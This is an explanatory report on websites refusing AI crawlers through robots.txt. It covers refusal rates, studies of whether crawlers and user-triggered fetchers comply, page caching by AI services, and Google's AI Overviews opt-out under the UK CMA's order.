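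News sites were the fastest to refuse AI crawlers. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) used archived robots.txt files to track news sites with good records for accuracy. The share that barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025.

Other researchers have surveyed different groups of sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the files of the world's million most visited websites. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, studied 9,611 news and media publishers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, randomly sampled 600 startups backed by the investor Y Combinator and got usable results for 569. Liu classified 202,335 sites that appeared among Google's top ten results for a large sample of American searches.

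| Sites | Date | What they refuse | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | At least one AI crawler | 60% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| News publishers with high ratings for factual reporting | Presented July 2026 | At least one AI crawler | 47% | Zhu |
| News outlets of all ratings | August–September 2025 | GPTBot | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
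| Thousand most visited sites | August–September 2025 | GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Million most visited sites | August–September 2025 | GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Sites in Google's top ten results | August 2026 | At least one of 17 AI crawlers | 10.8% | Liu |
| Business-software and finance startups | 7 October 2026 | At least one training crawler | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |

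Refusal rates mostly follow how much a site's owner depends on the text itself. News outlets sell what they write, while startups publish marketing pages and want as many readers as possible. Only 4% of shopping sites refused GPTBot. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, so they benefit if startups think about this subject. However, they set their rules for counting blocks before they collected the main data.

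### Why training crawlers meet more refusals

Site owners have more to gain from search crawlers, which can bring them visitors, than from training crawlers such as GPTBot. Among the million most visited sites, 10.6% refused GPTBot, while 6.5% refused ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher, and 6.0% refused Perplexity's crawler.

The real difference is probably larger. About 4% of the sites refused even Googlebot, presumably because most of them want no robots at all. Excluding those sites, about 6.6% refused GPTBot and 2% refused Perplexity's crawler.

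Zhu compared how each publisher treated different bots from the same AI company. Among outlets with high factual ratings, the share that refused training bots was 18 percentage points higher than the share that refused search bots. Among outlets with low ratings, the gap was four points.

Owners have other reasons to treat bots differently. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde*, *Bild* and several other newspapers had licensing deals with OpenAI and admitted its crawlers, but refused those of its competitors. These newspapers block crawlers partly to negotiate with AI companies. A crawler's reputation matters too. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 sites replaced their partial restrictions on it with a complete ban.

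News outlets distinguish less than the wider web does between crawling for training and fetching a page for one reader. In May 2025, 53% of the reputable sites refused GPTBot, which collects training data, and 45% refused ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a user's request. Some outlets that refused ChatGPT-User may have wanted to keep ChatGPT from summarising their articles for readers. Others probably copied a long list of AI bots, since a quarter of all the reputable sites refused more than ten.

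### Blocks that come with a button

Cloudflare offers its customers a managed robots.txt that adds rules against a list of AI crawlers with one click. Liu found 14,638 sites that refused Google-Extended, a name that site owners can block in robots.txt to keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models. On 9,198 of them, or 63%, the rule came from Cloudflare's managed file. The owners of the other 5,440 sites, 2.7% of the sample, had written the rule themselves.

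Someone who clicks the button presumably wants to keep AI companies out, but the click is little evidence of which bots they object to. The owner of the gardening site might have allowed search crawlers if they had gone through the list one name at a time. Zhu's results support this. The gap between refusals of training crawlers and refusals of search crawlers opened after OpenAI named GPTBot in 2023, then narrowed after Cloudflare introduced one-click blocking in July 2024, because refusals of search crawlers caught up.

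The button inflates the number of refusing sites much more than the amount of prominent content those sites hold. Nearly all the large sites in Liu's sample wrote their own rules. Among sites that refused Google-Extended, those with hand-written rules accounted for 88% of appearances in the top ten results.

Defaults also overstate how willing site owners are to admit AI crawlers. Only 55.6% of the million most visited sites had a robots.txt file, and 82.1% of the startups named no AI crawler. Their pages are open because nobody wrote a rule, which is no better evidence of a deliberate choice than a one-click block. Cloudflare's one-click block had little to do with the startups' refusals, though. Of the 18 that refused a training crawler, 15 named the crawler, and none of the rules was in a section that Cloudflare managed.

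### Reputable sites refuse more often

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared reputable news sites with sites that regularly publish false or misleading stories, using lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Using ratings from the same organisation, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual ratings refused GPTBot, as did 3.7% of those with low ratings. Politically neutral outlets refused it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

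Size explains part of the gap between reputable and misinformation sites, since bigger sites have staff who look after such files. Among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites, the two groups refused at similar rates, and the gap appeared only among less popular ones. Propaganda publishers may also want AI systems to repeat their content.

A server can also block a bot directly, whatever robots.txt says. The researchers tested this by requesting home pages under the names of two of Anthropic's bots. About 25% of reputable sites and 26% of misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler. For an older name, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18% and 10%. The sixfold gap in robots.txt reflects what sites ask of crawlers, and the gap in what crawlers can actually fetch may be much smaller. Many misinformation sites may block these bots only because their firewalls reject unfamiliar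 ones.

If crawlers do respect robots.txt, the effect on the mix of sources could be large. Misinformation sites made up about 13% of the sites with a robots.txt file in this sample. If every site that refused GPTBot dropped out, they would make up about 24% of the rest:

3,179 reputable sites × 47.5% ≈ 1,510 still open

493 misinformation sites × 95.2% ≈ 469 still open

469 ÷ (1,510 + 469) ≈ 24%

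The number of sites that refuse AI crawlers doesn't measure how many words those sites hold, and AI companies filter what they collect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb, a cleaned training dataset made from Common Crawl's public archive of web pages. They found that the share of its text from news outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases, though they don't claim that blocking caused the fall. The share of FineWeb that scored as educational rose slightly over a similar period, so the dataset did not get worse in every respect.

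Answers that draw on live pages are less vulnerable to refusals. Refusing Google-Extended doesn't keep a site out of AI Overviews. Liu found that sites that refused it were still cited on 40% of the overview pages where they ranked in the top ten, compared with 47% for sites that refused no AI crawler. ChatGPT's answers are more vulnerable because many reputable outlets refuse its user-triggered fetcher. If the fetcher obeys those refusals, a user who asks about a news story may get an answer drawn only from outlets that allow it.

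### Did blocking cost publishers readers?

Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers Business School and Ron Berman of the Wharton School provide the most detailed evidence on what sites lose by refusing AI crawlers. They studied 30 of the largest news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the *New York Times*, which together received about 70% of the traffic to the top 500 publishers. Of the 30 sites, 24 eventually blocked AI crawlers, mostly in the second half of 2023.

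Because the sites blocked at different times, Zhao and Berman could use a staggered difference-in-differences method, with sites that had not yet blocked as the comparison group. Suppose one newspaper blocks in August and another waits until November. If the first paper's visits fall by 10% in September and the second's fall by 3%, the estimated effect of blocking is a drop of about seven percentage points. Once the second paper blocks in November, the researchers compare both with publishers that still admit the crawlers. They ended the main analysis before AI Overviews arrived in May 2024, to avoid mixing its effect with that of blocking.

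Within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers, sites' weekly visits had fallen by about 7%. Three sources of traffic data gave similar figures, but only Similarweb's was clearly distinguishable from zero. Another source, Comscore, records the browsing of a panel of people, so the missing visits were probably not just those of the crawlers themselves.

The loss seems limited to the biggest publishers and may not last. It was about 7% among the 50 largest and 3% among the next 50, while publishers ranked 101 to 500 gained slightly. The last two results could easily be chance. In a longer follow-up of the 30 sites, the loss was no longer distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks.

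Zhao and Berman tested several other explanations for the loss. Before the blocking, visits to blockers and non-blockers had moved in parallel, and falling traffic did not predict which sites would block next. Of the 24 blockers, 19 changed nothing else in robots.txt around that time, and none changed its rules for the major search engines. When Zhao and Berman assigned random blocking dates instead, they found no consistent loss.

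Even so, it is hard to see how the block could have had an effect so quickly. The researchers suggest that chatbots mention a publisher less often if they can't read it, so fewer people think of visiting it. But blocking GPTBot would not remove what an already trained OpenAI model had learned about the *New York Times*, and ChatGPT Search didn't open until late 2024. ChatGPT could fetch some pages for users before then, but probably not enough to account for 7% of a large newspaper's readers.

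The sites that blocked AI crawlers may also have had a redesign, a stricter paywall or a cut in marketing at about the same time, and robots.txt would not necessarily show it. With only 30 sites, a busy month of news that favoured a few of them could also have affected the result, and it would appear in all three traffic sources. The estimate has also changed a lot. PPC Land's headline about an earlier draft put the loss at 23%.

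According to Liu, Lin (2026) found that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler. Rankings only compare sites with one another, so a lower rank doesn't show how many visits a site lost.

Lin's result makes the 7% loss harder to explain. Zhao and Berman counted a publisher as a blocker from its first rule against any AI crawler, and in 2023 those rules were aimed mainly at training. By January 2024, 45% of the reputable sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues followed refused GPTBot and 25% refused ChatGPT-User. If refusing training causes no loss, the 7% must have come from blocking ChatGPT-User or from something other than blocking. The second seems more likely, because chatbots sent so few readers to websites even in 2025.

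*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) suggests that publishers may need to reconsider blocking Google's AI because AI Overviews are so prominent. That advice doesn't apply to blocking Google-Extended, which doesn't affect whether a site appears in the overviews. It is relevant to the controls that remove a site from them, including a new one Google added in 2026.

A site loses little by refusing training crawlers, but refusing doesn't bring readers back either. If the gardening site refuses them all, AI models will still learn about leaf curl from other sites, and people will ask them about it just as often. A newspaper with exclusive reporting is in a better position, because an AI company might pay for that reporting.

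### More pictures, fewer articles

Zhao and Berman also looked at how publishers changed their pages and staffing after ChatGPT's launch. They measured these changes across all 30 publishers, so the changes are not effects of blocking.

Researchers counted the elements in the code of each news site's pages and compared the trend with 100 large retail sites. Elements that mark articles and sections fell by 31% relative to the retailers, interactive features such as buttons and forms rose by 68%, and advertising and tracking elements rose by 50%. The fall in article and section elements was less certain than the two increases, and a redesign can change the code without changing how much journalists write. But the number of new text pages in the Internet Archive also fell moderately, while the number of new images rose substantially.

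Publishers may be moving towards content that chatbots can't easily copy. Those that added more images that adapt to the reader's screen had somewhat better traffic trends, but that may be because successful publishers can afford better pages.

Job advertisements for writers, editors and similar roles declined but did not collapse. They fell more slowly than advertisements for other jobs at the same publishers, so their share held steady or rose. This is consistent with the layoffs at companies such as Business Insider, because advertisements reflect the hiring a publisher plans, not its dismissals. But it suggests that publishers were not singling out journalists for cuts.

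### Creators who can't edit the file

An illustrator whose page is on someone else's platform often can't edit robots.txt. Enze Liu, Elisa Luo and colleagues studied this problem in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025) by surveying artists and measuring popular websites. According to Mehri and colleagues, they found that use of AI rules in robots.txt grew quickly at first and then more slowly, and that a small but growing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers.

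Creators in this position have a few options, none of them very good:

- They can add a "noai" instruction to the page itself, if the platform lets them edit its code. Fewer than 0.2% of the million most visited sites use it, and it is only a request.
- They can move the work to their own address and put it behind a service such as Cloudflare that turns bots away at the network level. This doesn't depend on the bot's cooperation, but it may also shut out a search crawler that the creator wants to admit.
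- They can choose a platform that refuses on their behalf. Medium, a publishing platform, announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers. Its writers still depend on the company's choices, and in August 2026 Medium was not among the sites that refused Google-Extended.

*The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, an essay by a musician, argues that few people know about robots.txt and that those who do may keep putting off using it. Changing the file on the musician's own website would also protect only the copies there. The musician had released recordings on MySpace, SoundCloud, Spotify and other services, published sheet music through two companies, and played on other people's recordings.

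## Do AI crawlers and fetchers obey a site's refusal?

A refusal in robots.txt works only if a company has programmed its bot to read and follow the file. When a university closed one of its sites to AI crawlers in early 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's main crawlers stayed away completely, but several other companies' crawlers kept fetching pages. User-triggered fetchers obey robots.txt less reliably. OpenAI now says that the file may not apply to its fetcher, and researchers who tested the fetcher in autumn 2026 never saw it request the file.

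### Four versions of one robots.txt file

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran the most careful test of crawlers so far. They worked at Duke University, which let them change the robots.txt file of a busy university site and record what each bot did next. They tried four versions for two weeks each:

- the site's usual file, which closed only a few addresses
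- a file that asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages
- a file that closed everything except one directory
- a file that closed the whole site

At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines, so the experiment can't show whether Googlebot obeys a ban.

Each bot got a score between 0 and 1. Under the total ban, the score was the share of its requests that were for robots.txt itself, which any bot may read, so a bot that read the file twice and fetched eight pages scored 0.2. The average score was 0.62 for the waiting rule, 0.31 for the single open directory and 0.26 for the total ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots obey less as rules get stricter.

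The first average overstates the bots' compliance, because many of them already waited more than 30 seconds between pages before being asked to. Compliance also differs widely between companies, which the averages don't show.

| Bot | Company and purpose | One directory open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon, AI search | 1.00 | 1.00 |
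| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, fetching for users | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Applebot | Apple, AI search | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The first four bots in the table fetched no pages once the whole site was closed, so the general rule that bots obey strict files less doesn't hold for them. It isn't clear why OpenAI's two bots complied so poorly when one directory stayed open. Perhaps their software misread the exception, since ClaudeBot and Amazonbot followed the same file correctly.

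A company's public promise was a fairly good guide to whether its bots obeyed. Kim and colleagues list 18 bots whose operators had promised to follow robots.txt, and 11 of them scored above 0.9 under the total ban. None of the ten bots with no known promise scored above 0.4. A promise didn't guarantee compliance, though, since Apple had made one. According to Kim and colleagues, the smaller study *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found the same pattern. Of the seven AI bots that visited, the six whose operators promised to follow the file did so, and Bytespider, whose operator had made no promise, did not.

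During the total ban, 15 of 47 bots didn't request robots.txt, so they never detected the change in rules. On three other university sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked the file within a week. A new ban may therefore take some time to have any effect.

Some apparent disobedience may come from impostors, because any client can call itself Googlebot. Kim and colleagues looked for requests from networks a bot doesn't normally use, and found signs of impersonation for 18 bots. These requests were few (33 of Googlebot's 9,103 visits, for example), so impostors explain little of the disobedience on this site. The university's filters had probably kept other impostors out of the records.

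### What the companies promise now

OpenAI says site owners can set separate robots.txt rules for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler, and that its search systems take about 24 hours to respond to a change. It says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts each fetch. A site that refuses OAI-SearchBot is supposed to disappear from ChatGPT's search answers, though ChatGPT may still show a plain link to it. But if a user asks ChatGPT about one of the site's pages, ChatGPT-User may still fetch that page.

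PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI used to apply robots.txt rules to all three of its bots, but later removed ChatGPT-User from that sentence. The earlier wording fits what Kim and colleagues saw, since ChatGPT-User requested only robots.txt once the whole site was closed. In a help page for advertisers, OpenAI still says that its crawlers respect robots.txt and stop at once when a site refuses them, which is true only if ChatGPT-User doesn't count as a crawler.

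Anthropic makes the broadest commitment. It says that its training crawler, its search crawler and its user-triggered fetcher, Claude-User, all follow robots.txt and respect requests to slow down where appropriate. It also says they won't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. It warns site owners that blocking its network addresses may not work as a lasting opt-out, because a blocked bot can't read robots.txt. The commitment covers these three bots, and Anthropic deals separately with the browsers it runs so that Claude can carry out tasks on websites.

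Google makes the same distinction as OpenAI. Its crawlers follow robots.txt, but it tells site owners that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a person asked for the page. In 2025 Perplexity took the same position on its fetcher, Perplexity-User, while saying that PerplexityBot followed robots.txt. Kim and colleagues had recorded no such promise for PerplexityBot, and its score of 0.20 under the total ban suggests that it wasn't following robots.txt at the time.

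On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared way to refuse training. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt rule that names a use instead of a bot:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

A shared AI training opt-out saves site owners from learning the name of every company's training crawler. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will honour the rule from 1 February 2027 and that Google intends to start early that year. Microsoft will also stop honouring its older opt-out on 1 March, so sites that rely on it will have to switch. OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises to implement it "in the coming months" (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*). Anthropic says it has begun to recognise the signal, but that a rule naming ClaudeBot takes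 priority over it.

According to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*, the shared rule governs how companies use content, not whether their bots can fetch it. It does not help a newspaper that mainly wants to keep ChatGPT from summarising its articles for readers, because the ChatGPT-User bot isn't collecting training data.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

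In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using unidentified bots to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. Cloudflare said that it had set up new sites closed to all bots and that Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents. It said that ChatGPT, in the same test, had read robots.txt and stopped. Chowdhury cites the accusation against Perplexity as evidence that companies don't reliably honour robots.txt.

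Perplexity denied the accusation. A spokesman called Cloudflare's post a sales pitch and said the bot in question wasn't Perplexity's. The company then argued that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from another firm's browser service for Perplexity's. It also argued that an assistant opening a page at a user's request is acting for that user, not crawling.

The last argument, that Perplexity may fetch pages for its users, would not answer the charge even if it were right. A company that believes this can fetch pages under its own name, as OpenAI does, and let sites decide how to respond. The dispute about whose traffic it was is harder to settle from outside. Cloudflare had the records but also sells tools for blocking bots, and Perplexity had an obvious reason to deny the claim. The low score that Kim and colleagues gave PerplexityBot doesn't help much, because it concerns the declared crawler.

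Chowdhury argues that the episode exposes a weakness in robots.txt, regardless of who was right. The file depends on each bot identifying itself accurately, and a site has no way to check that it has.

### Pages with hidden codes

A site's log normally can't show which question caused a fetch, or whether the page was used in the answer. Chen, Canini and colleagues at KAUST, a Saudi university, solved both problems in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) by writing the pages and asking the questions themselves. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they tested the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They also ran some tests on Google and ten consumer apps.

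They set up two websites that served the same pages. One sat behind Cloudflare and the other answered requests directly, so that they could tell whether Cloudflare was affecting the results. A typical test went like this:

1. They created a new page of ordinary prose with a code in it that nobody could guess.
2. They added a tag to the page's address that belonged to one AI service, so that any request for that address had to come from a question to that service, whatever name the fetcher gave.
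3. They gave the service the address and asked it to quote the code.
4. They compared the answer with the website's log. If the code was right, the service had read the page and had not guessed.

They ran each test at least three times, each time with new pages, and the two websites gave nearly identical results.

Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, was the only one of the three observed requesting robots.txt. In 99.9% of cases, it had requested the file within the hour before it requested a page. It keeps the rules for about an hour before rereading them, so a new ban may take up to an hour to reach it. ChatGPT-User never requested the file.

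The result for xAI is weaker. The researchers found no request for robots.txt from its fetcher, but they would not have recognised one, because the fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser and they could not tag the file's address. xAI doesn't document whether its fetcher follows robots.txt. A site that wants to refuse the fetcher also has no name to list in the file.

Both test sites allowed every bot on every page, so Chen and colleagues could see whether a fetcher read robots.txt but not whether it would have obeyed a ban. Anthropic says that Claude-User follows robots.txt, and the fetcher's regular checks of the file make that believable. ChatGPT-User could in theory get the rules from another OpenAI bot that had read them, but given what OpenAI now says, it much more likely ignores them. If so, OpenAI's practice changed after early 2025.

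The published standard doesn't settle whether this counts as disobedience, because it sets rules for crawlers and doesn't cover fetches that a user triggers. It also leaves open whether a refusal has any legal force.

The ten consumer apps seemed no more careful about checking robots.txt. One clearly requested the file before its first page, five did not, two were unclear, and two never fetched the page.

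Chen and colleagues also tested whether fetchers slow down when a site asks them to. An overloaded server can reply with an error and a "Retry-After" message specifying how long to wait, which they set to ten seconds. No service waited and then retried. OpenAI retried too early after one of the two errors tested and didn't retry after the other. Anthropic gave up after one request, which spared the server further load. xAI sent several requests at once, as it did for nearly every page, with a median of six per question.

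A company's share of the fetching matters as much as its policy. Watanabe and Nakayashiki counted ChatGPT's fetches and referrals on one site, Glasp's. There, Claude-User, the fetcher that reads robots.txt, made fewer than 0.2% of the verified fetches by AI assistants, and ChatGPT-User made nearly all the rest. The count includes only bots that identify themselves, so it would miss xAI's.

### One fetch, many answers

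An AI company that has kept a copy of a page doesn't need to fetch it again. To test whether companies share those copies between users, Chen and colleagues asked about a page from one account and later asked about the same page from another. The second question asked for a different code, one that had not appeared in the first answer. If the second answer was right and the website had received no new request, the company must have stored the page.

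OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused a page fetched for one account when a second account requested it in every completed trial, even when the second account belonged to a different customer. In the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot shared pages between logins every time, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI always fetched the page again.

| Company | Stated policy for user-triggered fetcher | Did it request robots.txt? | How long it reused a test page |
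|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rules may not apply | No | About 30 minutes |
| Anthropic | Follows robots.txt | Yes | More than three days |
| xAI | None stated | No request found | More than a day |
| Google | Generally ignores robots.txt | Not tested | Fetched it again each time |

A website can send an instruction called Cache-Control with a page to state how long others may reuse a copy. Chen and colleagues tried 19 versions, including one that forbids storing the page. OpenAI and xAI behaved the same under every version. Anthropic did too until mid-October, when it began to fetch pages again if the site had forbidden storage, but it still reused pages marked as private.

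Reusing stored copies of pages puts less load on publishers' servers, but when a newspaper corrects an article, AI answers may repeat the mistake for a day or more. OpenAI drops its copies sooner, yet about 60% of its answers were still out of date after its fetcher had collected the corrected page. Stored copies may also delay the effect of a ban. If a site blocks Claude-User today, Anthropic might keep answering from a copy it already has, although the researchers didn't test that.

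The pattern also appeared on real websites. Chen and colleagues asked questions about 90 home pages that change often, and 65% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than an hour old. They also asked for the values of public counters that only go up, which let them calculate the age of each answer. Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

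This is why a site's owner can't tell from its log how many answers used its pages. Suppose 100 people a day ask an assistant about the same page, or one about every 14 minutes. If the company keeps a copy for 30 minutes, the log shows about one fetch for every three answers. If it keeps the copy for three days, one fetch serves about 300 answers. If it fetched and stored pages as xAI does, the log would show about six requests and then none for the next 130 answers.

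Some fetches produce no answer from the page. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded test pages in Markdown, a simple text format, then reported that it couldn't read them. xAI's fetcher downloaded long pages in full but used only the first half megabyte.

Reuse also affects how to read a figure from Glasp's site, where ChatGPT sent 0.81 visits for every page it fetched. If ChatGPT answered several people from each fetch, it sent fewer visits per answer than that figure suggests. Similarly, a publisher that charges for each fetch would be paid only once, however many people got an answer from the copy.

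How much this matters to a site depends on how often people ask about the same page within a short time, which Chen and colleagues could not measure from outside. Two people will rarely ask ChatGPT about the small gardening site's leaf curl page within the same half hour, so the site's log is probably close to right for ChatGPT. But when a newspaper breaks a big story, a thousand people might ask about it within half an hour, and the newspaper's log could show a single fetch.

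## Can a site leave Google's AI answers without leaving Google Search?

Since 31 August 2026, Google has offered every site owner a setting that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode without affecting its ordinary listings. Before that, an owner had to give up search traffic to get out. Almost no sites seem to have used the setting in its first eleven weeks, even among those that had already refused AI crawlers.

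### What each refusal costs

Google has offered four controls that bear on AI answers, and Liu sets out what each one does.

| Control | Available | Keeps a site out of AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Googlebot in robots.txt, or add "noindex" | Before AI Overviews existed | Yes | Pages disappear, or stay listed with no description |
| "nosnippet" or "max-snippet" | Before AI Overviews existed | Yes | Listings lose their text extract |
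| Block Google-Extended in robots.txt | Since September 2023 | No | None |
| Exclude the site in Search Console | Since 31 August 2026 (17 June for some UK owners) | Yes, and out of AI Mode and the AI features in Discover | None, according to Google |

Few publishers can afford to block Googlebot. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google's search results and its Discover article feed supplied 37% of referrals to a group of news and press publishers, more than all other outside sources combined (*Consultation*, 2026).

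Google produced the best evidence that "nosnippet" is not the milder option it appears to be. In 2019, while the European Union was considering a law on press extracts that Google opposed, Google tested shorter search listings. Even a moderate version, which showed the publication title, the address and a video thumbnail, cut traffic to news publishers by 45%, according to Google's *Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive*. Google published the figure to show how much its extracts were worth to newspapers, and the CMA now uses it to show how much traffic a newspaper loses by refusing them.

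Google had a reason to publish a large number, but Axel Springer had reported a similar loss of about 40% when its extracts disappeared in Germany. A newspaper that adds "nosnippet" on its own might lose more than the 45% in Google's test, because the test seems to have shortened news listings generally, while the newspaper's rivals would keep their extracts.

Hardly any sites gave up their text extracts in Google Search to stay out of its AI answers. Liu found that only 0.2% of 3.3 million listings lacked an extract. Among 15,721 sites with at least 20 listings each, only three lacked extracts on nearly all their listings, and two of those were government sites.

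Blocking Google-Extended doesn't hurt a site in Google Search, but it affects only Gemini, both the training of its models and the chatbot's answers. Sites that blocked it appeared in AI Overviews somewhat less often than sites that blocked nothing, but much of that gap arose because the two groups ranked for different searches and in different positions. At the same rank on the same page, and with the biggest sites given less weight, the gap was under three percentage points.

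### How regulators got a separate switch

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the CMA in 2025 that leaving AI Overviews by giving up search was "not commercially viable". On 30 June that year the Independent Publishers Alliance, a group with 45 members, complained to the European Commission, the EU's competition regulator. The Commission opened an investigation on 9 December 2025, partly into whether Google used publishers' content in AI Overviews without giving them a way to refuse.

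Google's new setting has complicated that case. The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with answers due by 28 August 2026, and the replies may determine whether the Commission considers the setting sufficient (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, 2026). The Commission asked whether publishers planned to use the setting and what commercial factors would influence them (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026).

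The case was still open at the end of October, when five French publishers' groups added their own complaint. They sent evidence from the French launch on 22 July, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. Google did not open the setting to all French sites until 40 days after that launch. If the Commission finds against Google, it can fine the company up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

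Britain moved faster because it has a newer law. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company without first proving an offence. It proposed rules for publishers' content on 28 January 2026. The same day, Google said it was exploring an opt-out specific to AI features in Search, though it warned against controls that would create a "fragmented or confusing experience" (Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*).

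The CMA imposed its order on 3 June. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google has to do the following:

- It must let publishers withhold pages from AI answers and from the training of AI models, inside and outside search. It does not have to remove text that a model has already learned from.
- It may not rank or display a site's ordinary results differently because the owner refused, or retaliate in other countries.
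- It may not get round a refusal by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site. It may still use open-source datasets that contain the same pages.
- It must attribute content clearly and give users a way to reach it.
- It must tell publishers how often its AI features show their pages and how often people click. The deadline for this and most other terms was 3 December 2026.
- It must offer a control for individual pages by 3 March 2027.

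The order covers answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the website is based. If it covered only British websites, a British newspaper could choose to leave the answers while its foreign competitors stayed in them by default.

Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could block one in robots.txt. The CMA thought this would work about as well as a setting but cost more. It also pointed out that Google's internal use of pages would still need checking with separate crawlers.

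The CMA said in January that it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on payment (CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026)). In June it said it would bring that work forward if needed.

Google announced its setting on the day of the order and began to honour it for some UK site owners on 17 June. It opened the setting worldwide on 31 August, which went beyond what the CMA had required.

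### Almost nobody left

Only a site's owner can see which option the site has chosen, so Liu had to infer which sites had opted out from Google's results pages. A site that opts out should keep its rank in the ordinary results, but Google should stop citing it in overviews.

Liu could check this with one company, Zyppy, which advises businesses on search marketing. Zyppy excluded its own site from Google's AI answers from 1 to 29 September and published the results. Shortly before, Google had cited Zyppy on 6 of the 10 overview pages where it ranked in the top ten. During the exclusion, Google cited it on none of 7 such pages. By Zyppy's own figures, its appearances in AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour.

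Liu then compared about 22,000 sites that refused at least one of 17 AI crawlers with about 180,000 that refused none. If the old search penalty kept any sites in the overviews against their owners' wishes, those sites are most likely to be in the first group.

The evidence on the first week comes from Serpstat, a search-data company that keeps each site's 50 most recent citations in overviews. A big site fills that list within a day or two. If a site had opted out on 1 September, its newest citation a week later would still have been dated 1 September. Among the 14,871 sites that block AI and had a full list, more than 99.5% had a citation from 6 or 7 September, the last two days on record.

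For the following weeks Liu used archived results pages for 129,000 American searches, each captured twice before 31 August and once after. Small sites often go without a citation by chance, but this did not become more common after the change. Among sites that blocked Google-Extended and ranked on only one captured page, 62% to 64% had no citation in the two periods before the change, and 62% had none afterwards. Among those that ranked on 20 or more pages, the share with no citation rose to 2.4% (eight sites) in September and fell back to 0.4% by November.

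A more sensitive test followed the same site on the same search and compared blockers with non-blockers. Google cited the blockers about 43% of the time before the change. If 3% of them had left, that rate should have fallen by about 1.3 points relative to the other sites. It rose by 1.1 points. Some of the rise had begun earlier, and Liu's most cautious version, which allows for that trend, gives a rise of 0.3 with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 0.86 to a rise of 1.46. A fall of 0.86 points would mean that about 2% of the blockers had left:

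0.86 ÷ 42.6 ≈ 2%

So the test could have missed a small exodus but not a large one.

These figures give less weight to the biggest sites. When every observation counts equally, the blockers' citation rate fell by 2.6 points, probably because Google changed how it picked sources in September rather than because of the blocking. The share of Amazon's pages that Google cited fell from 60% to 25% in the first week, but the shares for eBay and Home Depot, which didn't block Google-Extended, fell as far. Reddit's share also fell, then recovered by November.

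Liu also tracked 423 large blockers individually, and only Reuters fell to zero citations. Google had cited Reuters on half of its pages in September and cited it on none of 108 in November, while its ordinary listings kept their extracts, as we would expect after an opt-out. Reuters hasn't said whether it used the setting, though in June one of its managers said the company would be "probably testing as well". A drop to zero doesn't prove that a site opted out, because an unrelated site, allareacodes.com, also dropped to zero over the summer, before the setting opened worldwide, and later came back.

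Penske Media and Chegg both stayed despite their lawsuits. Google cited Penske's sites on 38% of their pages before the change and 43% in October and November.

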